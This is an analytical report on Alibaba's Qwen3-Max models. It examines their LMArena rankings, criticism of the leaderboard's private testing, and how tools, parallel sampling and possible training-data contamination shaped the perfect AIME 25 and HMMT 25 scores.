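No copy of the September ranking seems to have survived, so the only evidence for the original third place is Alibaba's own claim. LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview*, as archived on 17 October 2025, still ranked the preview third. The last column below is calculated from the scores.

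| Rank | Model | Score | Votes | Expected wins against the preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1451 | 54,137 | 52.4% |
| 1 | Claude Opus 4.1, thinking | 1446 | 21,340 | 51.7% |
| 1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 1445 | 6,312 | 51.6% |
| 1 | GPT-4.5 Preview | 1441 | 14,644 | 51.0% |
| 2 | ChatGPT-4o (March 2025) | 1440 | 40,052 | 50.9% |
| 2 | o3 | 1439 | 51,331 | 50.7% |
| 2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1438 | 6,174 | 50.6% |
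| 2 | gpt-5-high | 1437 | 23,629 | 50.4% |
| 2 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 1437 | 33,354 | 50.4% |
| 3 | Qwen3-Max-Preview | 1434 | 18,121 | – |

Nine models had higher scores, but even the leader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was expected to win only about 52% of votes against the preview. Third place and tenth place are both fair descriptions of this result. Someone using both models for ordinary chat would probably not have noticed the difference.

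The vote counts help explain the rank. A rough calculation gives the preview an interval of about 5 points either side, or 1429 to 1439. The interval would start at about 1448 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 1441 for Claude Opus 4.1 with thinking, so both were clearly ahead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking scored almost the same as Opus but had far fewer votes. Its interval would start at about 1436, which overlaps the preview's, so it didn't lower the preview's rank. LMArena's own intervals were probably a little wider because of the weighting.

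In October, the preview was still ahead of GPT-5-Chat, which ranked tenth. The broader claim that it beat GPT-5 did not hold, because gpt-5-high scored three points higher, though that gap is too small to show which model voters preferred.

### The September release ranked lower

Alibaba cited the preview's third place when it launched the September release, which did not yet have its own LMArena score. LMArena added the release on 30 September. By 17 October it ranked 10th, tied with GPT-5-Chat and seven places below the preview it was meant to improve on.

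The drop was smaller than it looks, because so many models scored so close together that a few points can change a rank a lot. LMArena also ranked the models in seven narrower categories. The September release ranked above the preview in two, level with it in two and below it in three, and the gap was never more than two ranks.

The preview also scored higher than the September release in later results. AITNT News (2025), which copies data from the leaderboard, listed the preview's coding score on 2 December as 1458 ± 8.6 from about 5,400 votes and the September release's as 1441 ± 13.0 from about 2,000. The intervals overlap, but coding was one of the two areas in which Alibaba said the newer model was better. In April 2026, AITNT News (2026) listed the preview at 1403 and the September release at 1379 in one category, and the intervals did not quite overlap. A 24-point lead corresponds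 to winning about 53 per cent of votes between the two models.

So voters probably slightly preferred the preview. The September release was still better at using tools, a skill that ordinary chat votes hardly test. The extra training for code and tools may also have made the model's conversation slightly worse, but Alibaba has published nothing that would settle this.

### The smaller model had also come third

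An earlier Qwen model had also reached third place. On 2 August 2025, GMT8 Press' *Qwen takes 3rd place globally* (2025) reported that Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, the open non-thinking model from July, had scored 1433 and ranked third overall. The preview scored 1434 in October, which makes it look as though quadrupling the parameters added only one point.

That comparison is misleading because the scores are more than ten weeks apart. By 17 October the smaller model had dropped to rank 11, while the preview held rank 3. Six of the ten highest-scoring models in October, including the preview, had joined the leaderboard after the smaller model, so some of its fall came from new competition rather than any change in how well it answered.

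Scores also shift over time because they describe strength relative to the other models and because LMArena keeps changing which votes it counts. On 8 September it began to filter out image requests that users had sent to the text arena by mistake, and on the 17th it removed votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns. It reworked its whole data pipeline in January 2026. Users' requests change as well. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* examined how they had shifted between April and July 2025. Comparing two models' scores on the same date is safer than comparing one model's August score with another's October score.

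In December's coding scores, the preview had 1458 points and the smaller model 1443, which gives the preview an expected win rate of 52 per cent. The September release, with 1441, was level with the smaller model and with Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct, which has less than a tenth as many parameters. Alibaba's previous Max model, Qwen2.5-Max, was 100 points behind the preview, so voters could easily tell those two apart, but they could hardly tell the preview from Alibaba's best smaller models.

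### Criticism of the leaderboard

Four months before the preview, researchers at the AI company Cohere and several universities criticized LMArena in detail in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025). They examined records of 2 million battles and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. Some of the researchers had submitted Cohere's models to the leaderboard, which gave them inside knowledge but also a stake in the outcome. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, later accepted the paper.

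"The Leaderboard Illusion" mainly criticized private testing. LMArena let companies enter unreleased models under codenames, collect votes on them and publish only the score of the version they released. The paper counted 27 private models from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. Testing before release was common by then, and Arena (2025) counted more than 300 pre-release evaluations over the site's first two years.

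A company that tests many versions and publishes the highest-scoring one benefits partly from luck, because some versions will score higher by chance even if all are equally good. Singh and colleagues tested this by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model on the live site. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

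LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* pointed out that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlapped, so the difference between their scores was ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that can choose between two noisy scores will choose the higher one.

How much this matters depends on the number of votes. The critics' paper gives conflicting results for its simulation, with a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena's technical reply, objected that the critics had chosen the width of the bell curve from which the simulation drew scores, and that this width determined the result. LMArena's own simulation, which started from real votes, produced a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. The gain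 then shrinks as new votes come in.

LMArena's estimate of the effect of luck alone is more believable, since it uses the site's actual scoring method. But 11 points is still a lot on a leaderboard where 17 points separated first from tenth. Luck is also only part of the advantage, because if the versions really differ, the winner's lead will not disappear with more votes. LMArena regards this as the benchmark working as intended, while the critics worry that companies will select for what LMArena's voters like rather than for general quality.

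The critics had a recent example in Meta's Llama 4, whose highly ranked entry was not the model the public could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made clear that it had customised the entry for human preference.

Another complaint was that LMArena showed some companies' models far more often than others. According to Singh and colleagues, Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30 per cent. On some days a single Google or OpenAI model appeared in up to 34 per cent of battles, while the highest figure for Reka, a small company, was 3.3 per cent. A company whose models appear in more battles gets more user requests to train on. When the researchers raised the share of LMArena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on Arena-Hard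 rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent.

LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often to improve users' experience, and that any company could test as many versions as the site had room for. It also noted that Arena-Hard has 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge, so the training experiment didn't show that a model would gain as much with human voters. The experiment is still relevant to Alibaba's own comparisons because they included Arena-Hard v2.

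No published evidence shows that Alibaba privately tested versions of Qwen3-Max on LMArena, and the critics' data ends more than four months before the preview's release. The short gap between the preview's release and its listing is not evidence of private testing either. The model collected about 430 votes a day up to mid-October, and at that rate it would have had almost 1,300 in three days, more than the 1,000 that Arena's current policy requires for a released model (Arena, 2026).

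On 18 September, ten days after the preview joined, LMArena began marking some scores as "preliminary". The tag applies to a model that the site tested anonymously before release, and stays until the model has received enough new votes. LMArena had promised such a label in its reply to the critics, though at that point only for cases where more than ten versions were tested in parallel. By October the preview had over 18,000 votes, so a lucky start could have had little effect on its score. The tag does not address the other concern, that companies may tune their models to voters' tastes.

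### LMArena did not rank the thinking versions

The third place belongs only to the non-thinking model. Arena's changelog lists the preview and the September release, but not Qwen3-Max-Thinking, up to October 2026. The December 2025 coding scores that AITNT News copied cover 30 Alibaba models, but Qwen3-Max-Thinking isn't among them. The qwen3-max-preview entry predates that model's thinking mode by almost two months, and Alibaba left the mode off by default, so the entry's votes are almost certainly for answers given without thinking.

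A thinking version might not have ranked higher. LMArena's October ranking included thinking and non-thinking versions of four Alibaba models, and voters preferred the non-thinking version of each.

| Model | Rank without thinking | Rank with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B, April 2025 | 31 | 53 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B, July 2025 | 11 | 29 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B | 11 | 34 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 25 | 57 |

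Other companies' models did not show this pattern. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each ranked one place higher with thinking, and DeepSeek-V3.1 ranked the same with or without it. Thinking raised the benchmark scores of Alibaba's July model, but it seems to have made the replies of Alibaba's 2025 models less appealing to LMArena's voters.

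## How did Qwen3-Max-Thinking reach full marks on AIME 25 and HMMT 25?

Alibaba got these scores by letting Qwen3-Max-Thinking write and run programs while it worked, and by using extra computation for parallel attempts at each problem. An ordinary request did not include either aid. The company first announced the scores in September 2025 and repeated them on 3 November, when it opened the thinking preview to users.

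### The two contests

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination, or AIME, is for school students who did well in a qualifying contest. They have three hours for 15 problems and may not use calculators. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and a wrong answer earns nothing. The median contestant in 2024 solved about five problems. There are two papers each year, and AIME 25 consists of the 30 problems from both 2025 papers.

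Students at Harvard and MIT organise the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). The AI test uses the 30 problems from the tournament's individual rounds: ten in algebra and number theory, ten in geometry and ten in combinatorics (the mathematics of counting). An answer can be any exact expression, such as a fraction or a square root.

Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities* rates the difficulty of contest problems from 1, an easy word problem, to 10, the hardest problem any high-school contest has set. It puts AIME problems between 2 and 6, HMMT problems between 5 and 6, and International Mathematical Olympiad problems, which require full proofs, between 7 and 9. Only the final answer counts on the AIME and in HMMT's individual rounds, so a program can grade a model's answers.

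HMMT is held twice a year, in February and November. Alibaba's September announcement called the test "HMMT", and McGuinness's *Qwen Goes to the Max* called it "HMMT 25". Both names must refer to the February contest, because the November one had not yet been held. Alibaba Cloud's January 2026 announcement of the final version listed the February and November contests separately.

The last problem on the first 2025 AIME paper is one of the hardest of the 30. Contestants must count the ordered triples of positive whole numbers (a, b, c), each at most 3⁶ (729), for which a³ + b³ + c³ is a multiple of 3⁷ (2,187), and give the last three digits of the count.

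A solution by hand starts from the fact that every cube leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 8 when divided by 9. Three cubes can therefore add up to a multiple of 9 only if all three numbers are multiples of 3, or if exactly one is.

- If exactly one number is a multiple of 3, it can be in any of three positions and have any of 243 values. One of the other two numbers can have any of 486 values. The hard step is to prove that exactly one value of the last number then completes the triple. This gives 3 × 243 × 486 = 354,294 triples.
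- If all three are multiples of 3, dividing the sum by 27 leaves a smaller problem of the same kind, which gives 531,441 triples.

The total is 885,735, so the answer is 735. When Epoch AI examined Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, no model in its data had solved this problem without tools.

### What Alibaba disclosed

Alibaba Cloud published the scores under the heading "Qwen3-Max-Thinking (Heavy)". It said the model used a code interpreter and "parallel test-time compute techniques", and was still undergoing intensive training. xAI had already used the word "Heavy" for this kind of system in July, when *Grok 4* (2025) introduced Grok 4 Heavy, which uses parallel computation to consider several hypotheses at once.

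Alibaba did not say how many times it ran the model on each problem, how it combined the answers or how many tokens each run could use. It did not say whether the 100 per cent came from one pass through the problems or was an average over several. It also gave no score for the same unfinished model without the two aids, which would have shown how much they contributed.

Other developers did publish such details. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released its trillion-parameter model Kimi K2 Thinking about six weeks after Alibaba's announcement. Moonshot stated in its launch post that heavy mode ran the model eight times on each problem and then combined the results. For the ordinary AIME and HMMT scores, the model could use up to 96,000 tokens of reasoning, and Moonshot averaged the scores over 32 runs without tools and 16 runs with Python.

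### What a code interpreter adds

A model with a code interpreter can run a short program partway through a problem, then use the output to continue reasoning or correct the program.

On the AIME problem about cubes, this replaces the argument about remainders with a direct count. The simplest program would check all 729³ triples, about 387 million of them. A slightly better one needs to go through only the 531,441 pairs of a and b:

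```python
from collections import Counter

limit, modulus = 3**6, 3**7
numbers = range(1, limit + 1)

# How many values of c leave each remainder when cubed?
remainders = Counter(c**3 % modulus for c in numbers)

# For each a and b, look up how many values of c complete the triple.
total = sum(remainders[-(a**3 + b**3) % modulus]
            for a in numbers for b in numbers)

print(total, total % 1000)   # 885735 735
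```

The model still has to translate the question into code correctly, but it no longer needs to find the structure that makes the problem solvable by hand, and it can't make an arithmetic mistake. Epoch AI used this same problem to argue that companies should not give models Python on contests meant for pen and paper.

Code also helps with other kinds of problems. Problem 9 on the same paper is to find a point where the parabola y = x² − 4 crosses its image after a 60-degree rotation around the origin. Models usually substitute one equation into the other and get an equation with an x⁴ term, which an algebra program can solve directly.

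Some problems can't be solved by checking every case. One HMMT problem is to find the probability that the line through two random points inside a regular hexagon crosses a pair of opposite edges. There are infinitely many pairs of points, but a program can draw a million at random and estimate the probability to about three decimal places. The contest requires an exact answer, so the estimate isn't enough, but it would rule out most wrong answers. Grok 4 solved this problem without code, by setting up an integral over four variables, and was the first model to do so in tests by MathArena, a project that runs AI models on recent contests.

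### What parallel sampling adds

A language model chooses each token partly at random, so it can reason differently and reach a different answer each time it runs on the same question. Parallel sampling uses this variation. Its simplest form runs the model several times and submits the most common answer.

Suppose each run is right with probability p, and the runs are independent. The chance that more than half of n runs are right is:

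P = sum of C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over every k greater than n/2

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n runs are right. For a model that is right 70 per cent of the time, five runs give:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 ≈ 0.84

The table gives the chance of a correct majority for three levels of accuracy.

| Accuracy of one run | 3 runs | 5 runs | 9 runs | 15 runs |
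|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 27% | 21% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 90% | 95% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Voting helps when the model is usually right and hurts when it is usually wrong. The 40 per cent row is somewhat pessimistic for contest problems, because the wrong runs may give many different answers, and the correct answer can then be the most common one with less than half of the votes.

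A small gain in accuracy on each problem can greatly raise the chance of a perfect score. A model that gets each problem right 95 per cent of the time has only a 21 per cent chance of getting all 30 right in one pass. If a majority of five independent runs decides each answer, that chance rises to 97 per cent.

Real runs are not independent, however, because the same model answers the same question each time and only the random choice of tokens differs. If the wording of a problem misleads the model in one run, it will probably do so in others, and several runs may then agree on the same wrong answer.

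The problems also vary in difficulty. A model that always solves half of them and has a 40 per cent chance on each of the others would average 70 per cent. A majority vote over 15 runs would lower its score to about 61 per cent, because the vote would usually fail on the harder half. So the calculation for a 70 per cent model applies to a single problem that the model gets right 70 per cent of the time, not to a whole test on which it averages 70 per cent.

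There are other ways to combine the runs. In Kimi K2 Thinking's heavy mode, the model reviews all eight attempts and produces a final answer. In its tests on olympiad proofs, MathArena had each model write 32 solutions and then judge them in pairs until one was left. These methods can sometimes recover a correct answer that most runs missed. If five runs misread the problem the same way and three use a program that checks the right condition, a vote picks the wrong answer, but a model that compares the attempts may detect the mistake. Alibaba did not say which method it used in September, and the heavy mode it described in January worked differently.

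The obvious drawback is cost. According to *Kimi K2 Thinking Outperforms Proprietary Models*, eight parallel runs take eight times the usual computation.

### How much the aids added for other models

Kimi's launch post compared several models with no tools, with Python and in heavy mode. GPT-5's heavy score is from GPT-5 Pro, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes as thinking for longer with parallel test-time compute. The table adds Alibaba's two scores.

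| Model | AIME 25: no tools | AIME 25: Python | AIME 25: heavy | HMMT 25: no tools | HMMT 25: Python | HMMT 25: heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 94.5 | 99.1 | 100 | 89.4 | 95.1 | 97.5 |
| GPT-5 | 94.6 | 99.6 | 100 | 93.3 | 96.7 | 100 |
| Grok 4 | 91.7 | 98.8 | 100 | 90.0 | 93.9 | 96.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.0 | 100 | – | 74.6 | 88.8 | – |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking, in training | not published | not published | 100 | not published | not published | 100 |

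On AIME 25, most of the gain came from Python, which added between 4.6 and 7.1 points for the three models that also have a heavy score. Heavy mode then added about one point or less. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 100 with Python alone. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open model with about a fiftieth of Qwen3-Max's parameters, scored 98.7 with tools in OpenAI's own tests.

Full marks were harder to reach on HMMT 25 than on AIME 25, so Alibaba's HMMT result was the more unusual of the two. Heavy mode added another two to three points on HMMT after Python. Of the other systems, only GPT-5 Pro solved every problem. Grok 4 Heavy scored 96.7, or 29 of 30 problems.

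A code interpreter doesn't help every model. In Moonshot's test, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 89.3 on AIME 25 without tools but only 58.1 with Python, probably because it could not combine tools with its thinking mode. Qwen3-Max-Thinking could evidently combine the two, but without its intermediate scores nobody can tell how much reasoning, code and repeated attempts each contributed to its 100 per cent.

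### What users received on 3 November

The Qwen team described the November release as an early preview and an intermediate checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training. According to Toolnavs' *Qwen releases early preview of Qwen3-Max-Thinking*, the team repeated that the model had scored 100 per cent on both contests using tools and scaled test-time compute, and invited people to try the current version in Qwen Chat or through the API.

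The announcement mentioned the conditions, but it placed the scores next to an invitation to use a model that ran without them. It also left unclear whether Alibaba had run the tests again on the November checkpoint or was repeating the September result. Later coverage did not distinguish between the two. In January, 36Kr's *那个用半成品刷爆SOTA的Qwen3超大杯推理版,现在正式上线* (2026) credited the full marks to the "early preview", and its headline called that version half-finished.

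API users almost certainly received a single run. In its log entry for 3 November, Alibaba Cloud says that thinking mode improved the model's reasoning, especially in programming, mathematics and science. It doesn't mention a heavy mode or the built-in code interpreter that came with the January snapshot. Digital Watch wrote that early adopters could test tool use, but through the API this was ordinary tool calling with the developer's own tools.

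A developer could have built something similar by connecting a Python tool, sending each problem several times and counting the answers. At the lowest Singapore rate, eight runs on all 60 problems would have cost at most about $236 in reasoning tokens, even if every run used the whole 81,920-token allowance. But the results would have applied only to the developer's own system, because Alibaba had not published enough detail to copy its set-up.

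xAI and OpenAI, by contrast, sold the heavy versions of their models. Subscribers to the most expensive Grok plan could use Grok 4 Heavy, and ChatGPT Pro subscribers could use GPT-5 Pro. Moonshot warned its users about the difference between test and product: the chat mode on its website had fewer tools and took fewer steps, so it might not reproduce the published scores. Toolnavs gave a similar warning about Qwen, noting that public leaderboards usually use fixed settings without tools or extra computation.

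### Was it the first Chinese model to do this?

The November release attracted wide attention after the South China Morning Post reported it on November 4. Ground News' *Alibaba’s AI aces top global maths contests, challenging OpenAI’s dominance* (2025) lists the story. 961today's *Alibaba* called the model the first of its kind in China to reach this level. *AIME'25 Perfect Score! Qwen's Seven-Model Release Sparks Major Family Update* made the same claim about the September release. Alibaba's English announcement in September described the model's reasoning as "unprecedented" but did not call it the first Chinese model to get full marks.

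OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini reached full marks on AIME 25 before Qwen3-Max-Thinking did. On 16 April 2025, OpenAI (2025) reported 100 per cent for both models when they could use Python and the most common of eight answers was scored. Single runs with Python averaged 98.4 per cent for o3 and 99.5 per cent for o4-mini. OpenAI warned readers not to compare these scores with those of models without tools. Alibaba used the same general method five months later but did not state the number of runs or how it combined them.

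Grok 4 Heavy followed in July with 100 per cent on AIME 25. In August, GPT-5 Pro got full marks on both AIME 25 and HMMT 25, about seven weeks before Alibaba announced the same result. Vellum's *GPT-5 Benchmarks* notes that GPT-5 Pro's perfect AIME score also depended on Python. Without tools, the standard GPT-5 scored 94.6 on AIME 25 and 93.3 on HMMT 25, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025).

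The narrower claim that Qwen3-Max-Thinking was the first Chinese model to get full marks on both contests is probably right, since no earlier Chinese report of this seems to exist. However, the claim depends entirely on Alibaba's own test.

Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November, days after the thinking preview, and Willison's *Kimi K2 Thinking* (2025) covered it the same day. The model's heavy mode matched Alibaba's 100 on AIME 25 and scored 97.5 on HMMT 25, three-quarters of one problem short of full marks. NVIDIA's *Kimi K2 Thinking* lists the same scores. Moonshot published the model's weights, so other people could run it eight times themselves and check the scores.

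## What do the full marks show about the model's mathematics?

The two perfect scores are good evidence that Alibaba's complete system, with its code interpreter and parallel attempts, could solve nearly any short-answer problem at the level of these contests. They are weaker evidence about the single answers ordinary users received from the model alone. The scores also come from only 60 problems, all public for months beforehand, and no outsider seems to have reproduced them.

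### How much 30 problems can show

Suppose a system solves each problem of a certain kind with probability p, independently of the others. Its chance of solving all 30 is then p³⁰. A standard way to find the lowest plausible value of p is to ask when a perfect score would happen only one time in 20:

p³⁰ = 0.05

p = 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.905

Full marks on one contest are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true success rate as low as about 90 per cent. Treating the two contests as one test of 60 problems raises this lower limit to 0.05^(1/60), or about 95 per cent, although HMMT problems are harder on average than AIME problems.

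Grok 4 Heavy answered 29 of the 30 HMMT 25 problems correctly, and the same method gives a lower limit of about 85 per cent for that score. A difference of one problem is too small to show that Qwen3-Max-Thinking was the better system.

The calculation assumes that Alibaba ran one set-up once. If the company tried several and published the best result, the true rate could be lower. If the 100 per cent was an average over many runs, the model solved these particular problems more reliably than a single run could show, but each contest still had only 30 problems.

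Small contests can still rank models fairly well. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested the reliability of their project's scores. They drew 100 solutions per problem from each of four models and calculated 25 separate scores for each model, using four solutions per problem each time. Each model's scores varied little. Models that did well on AIME 25 also tended to do well on HMMT 25 and on a contest from Carnegie Mellon University, with rank correlations above 0.8.

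Repeating the same problems measures only the randomness in a model's answers, not the luck of which problems the organisers set. Even 130 problems from four contests were too few to separate the best models. GPT-5, Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4 averaged between 90.4 and 91.3 per cent, each with a margin of error of about 2.5 points. MathArena's formula for that margin uses p(1 − p), which is zero for a perfect score, so 30 out of 30 would wrongly appear to prove a 100 per cent success rate.

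### Had the model seen the problems?

The two AIME exams took place on 6 and 12 February 2025, according to *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents that uses the exams as a test. Alibaba announced its scores more than seven months later, while the model was still in training. The problems and solutions were online throughout that time, and Alibaba has not said whether it removed them from its training data.

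When test problems end up in a model's training data, researchers call it contamination. A contaminated model may recall an answer instead of working it out. Developers can also gain an unfair advantage without training on the problems, by choosing the version of a model that scores best on the test.

The most detailed evidence about Qwen models comes from Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*. They cut off the end of each problem, gave the model the rest, and checked whether it could reproduce the missing text word for word. A model that has never seen a problem can rarely do this when much of the text is missing. The table shows the percentage of problems completed exactly by Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an earlier Alibaba mathematics model, and by Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

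| Test | Qwen, given 80% of the text | Qwen, given 60% | Llama, given 80% | Llama, given 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (older contest problems) | 65.8 | 54.6 | 17.8 | 3.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 56.7 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 16.7 | 0 | 10.0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025 version) | 5.0 | 0 | 5.0 | 0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorised parts of the older tests. It answered 53.6 per cent of MATH-500 problems correctly when it saw only the first 60 per cent of each one, compared with 2.4 per cent for Llama. On AIME 2025 it did little better than Llama, and its few exact completions were probably of problems with easily guessed endings.

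The low AIME 2025 figures are no reassurance about Qwen3-Max, because Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024, before the 2025 contest existed. AIME 2024 is the better comparison because it was already public when Alibaba trained Qwen2.5, as AIME 2025 was when it trained Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of six of the 30 AIME 2024 problems when given 60 per cent of it.

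Wu and colleagues also trained the model with reinforcement learning that rewarded answers at random, and its MATH-500 score still rose. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which the model could not have seen, only rewards for correct answers produced a steady improvement. The team concluded that the random rewards had helped the model retrieve memorised answers.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports the same contamination pattern in Qwen3-8B, a small model from the same generation as Qwen3-Max, but not in Llama or the open model OLMo. This makes it more likely that Qwen3-Max also saw well-known mathematics tests during training. However, the paper's main evidence concerns older tests such as MATH-500, not AIME 25 or HMMT 25.

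Balunovic and colleagues looked for contamination by comparing each model's scores on the 2024 and 2025 contests, using human contestants' results to adjust for difficulty. Many models did 10 to 20 per cent better on AIME 2024 than the adjustment predicted. Alibaba's QwQ-Preview-32B, an early reasoning model, did about 40 per cent better, the largest gap in the study. The gaps were much smaller for HMMT, probably because the contest is less prominent and fewer training sets include it. Alibaba's full marks on HMMT 25 are therefore somewhat stronger evidence of ability than those on AIME 25.

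Problems in a new contest can also resemble older ones. Using OpenAI's Deep Research tool, the MathArena team found similar versions of eight AIME 25 problems and one HMMT 25 problem online. Most of the nine were among the easier problems, and the team judged that the overlap did not affect the overall results.

None of these studies tested Qwen3-Max. They show that earlier Alibaba models had memorised public mathematics problems, so it is reasonable to suspect contamination, but they do not show how much it contributed to the full marks. It may have contributed little, since other systems also solved almost all of the problems when they could use code and make several attempts.

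### What outside testers measured

Outside testers ran several versions of Qwen3-Max on contest mathematics, but nobody appears to have published a run with Alibaba's September set-up.

| Version | Test | Tester | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preview, non-thinking | AIME 2024 and 2025, 60 problems | Vals AI | 60.7 |
| September release | AIME 2024 and 2025, 60 problems | Vals AI | 81.0 |
| September release | OTIS Mock AIME, 45 problems | Epoch AI | 73 |
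| Thinking preview | AIME 2025, 30 problems | Artificial Analysis | 82.3 |

The 82.3 in the last row is the closest independent check on the full marks. It belongs to the thinking preview, although Design for Online, which copies scores from Artificial Analysis, lists it under the name Qwen3 Max Thinking with a description that fits the final version. The evidence is the page's other scores, which include 12 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam and 53.8 per cent on IFBench, a test of following instructions. In its January analysis, Artificial Analysis gave the final version 26 and 71 per cent on those tests and said that the first score had doubled and the second had risen from 54.

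A score of 82.3 means the thinking preview solved about 25 of the 30 problems. That is only slightly better than the September release, which Artificial Analysis put at 80.7 without thinking, and clearly worse than the smaller Qwen3-235B thinking model, at 91.0. Alibaba's 100 is 17.7 points above the preview's score, while the largest gain from Python in Moonshot's comparison was 13 points, for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Parallel attempts may account for the rest of the gap. Alibaba may also have used a different checkpoint in September or allowed longer reasoning.

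Vals AI's *AIME* averages the results of eight attempts at each of 60 problems, half of them from 2024. Vals AI had looked forward to testing a reasoning version of the preview, but its AIME table includes neither the thinking preview nor the final version. In *Qwen 3 Max* (2025), Vals AI called the September release's AIME improvement over the preview incremental, but its later table shows a 20-point difference. Artificial Analysis found a difference of less than six points.

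Outside scores are often lower than a developer's own, as they were for the preview. Vals AI measured 85.4 for Kimi K2 Thinking, while Moonshot reported 94.5 on AIME 25 without tools. A lower outside score does not prove that a developer's figure is wrong, especially when the problems and settings differ.

According to Epoch AI's *OTIS Mock AIME 2024-2025*, students in an olympiad training programme wrote the problems for the OTIS Mock AIME, an unofficial imitation of the contest. Epoch AI measured 73 per cent for the September release and 87 per cent for the Qwen3-235B thinking model. The problems are less famous than the real AIME's, so these scores are some evidence that neither model depends entirely on memorised contest answers.

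Two results from December 2025 show that repeated attempts can raise a model's score. Wizwand's *Mathematical Reasoning on AIME 2025 (Pass@k and Voting Metrics)*, a collection of results from research papers, lists 95.4 per cent for a single attempt by the Qwen3-235B thinking model. A majority vote over eight attempts raised this to 96.7 per cent, or 29 of the 30 problems. For every problem, at least one of the eight attempts was right. A perfect method of choosing between attempts would therefore have given full marks to a model with less than a quarter of Qwen3-Max's parameters.

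Wizwand's *Mathematical Reasoning on AIME 2025 (Pass@32, Memory, Length)* lists Qwen3-Max at 96 per cent, counting a problem as solved if any of 32 attempts was correct. The entry does not specify the version or mode. If it refers to the non-thinking September release, as the name suggests, then the model fell just short of full marks without thinking, even with 32 attempts at each problem.

MathArena would have been the natural independent check on HMMT, but the main results in its paper don't include Qwen3-Max. It gives each model four attempts per problem and averages the results, without voting or, for contests of this kind, a code interpreter. MathArena also publishes the models' complete answers, including about 7,900 for AIME 25. Alibaba released no such record for its perfect scores, so readers cannot check whether the model reasoned its way to an answer, found it by trying every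 case, or recalled it.

### Why 98.0 can follow 100

In January 2026, Alibaba Cloud reported that the final version had scored 98.0 on HMMT February 25. The company had claimed a score of 100 on the same contest in September. Its new table left out AIME 25 and added HMMT November 25, on which the model scored 94.7.

The lower February score may reflect different test conditions rather than a worse model. In September, Alibaba Cloud specified the use of a code interpreter and parallel attempts. The January table lists Humanity's Last Exam once without tools and once "w/ tools", which suggests that the other question-and-answer tests, including HMMT, ran without them. Alibaba also reported its heavy-mode results separately. The 98.0 is therefore most likely a score for single answers without code. Alibaba did not state this, and neither HMMT row has a numbered note, although six of the table's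 19 rows do.

The scores also appear to be averages over several runs. On 30 problems, 98.0 per cent is 29.4 correct answers and 94.7 per cent is about 28.4, so neither can come from a single run. Five is the smallest number of runs that fits both scores, with 147 and 142 correct answers out of 150, though larger numbers such as 32 would also fit.

A model that solves each of the 30 problems 98 per cent of the time would get a perfect score in about 55 per cent of its passes (0.98³⁰). If it had the same average but made all its mistakes on one hard problem, it would get a perfect score in 40 per cent. Either way, a model that averages 98.0 could sometimes score 100 without extra computation. If the January score did come without tools, it is arguably the better result, since GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking had both scored below 94 on the same contest without tools.

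HMMT November 25 partly tests for contamination, because it took place after Alibaba had announced the full marks. If the model had relied heavily on memorised February problems, its score should have fallen unusually far on the November ones. Qwen3-Max-Thinking's score fell by 3.3 points, or one problem. In the same table, Gemini 3 Pro's fell by 4.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2's by 2.3. The November contest may simply have been a little harder for all three. The check isn't conclusive, because the final version came out about two months after the November contest and the other models may themselves have been contaminated.

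### Contests that no longer separate models

By early November 2025, at least seven systems, including Qwen3-Max-Thinking, had reached 100 per cent on AIME 25, all using code, repeated attempts or both. Small models later came close. LLM Stats' *AIME 2025* lists 99.2 per cent for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has 30 billion parameters and uses only 3 billion for each token.

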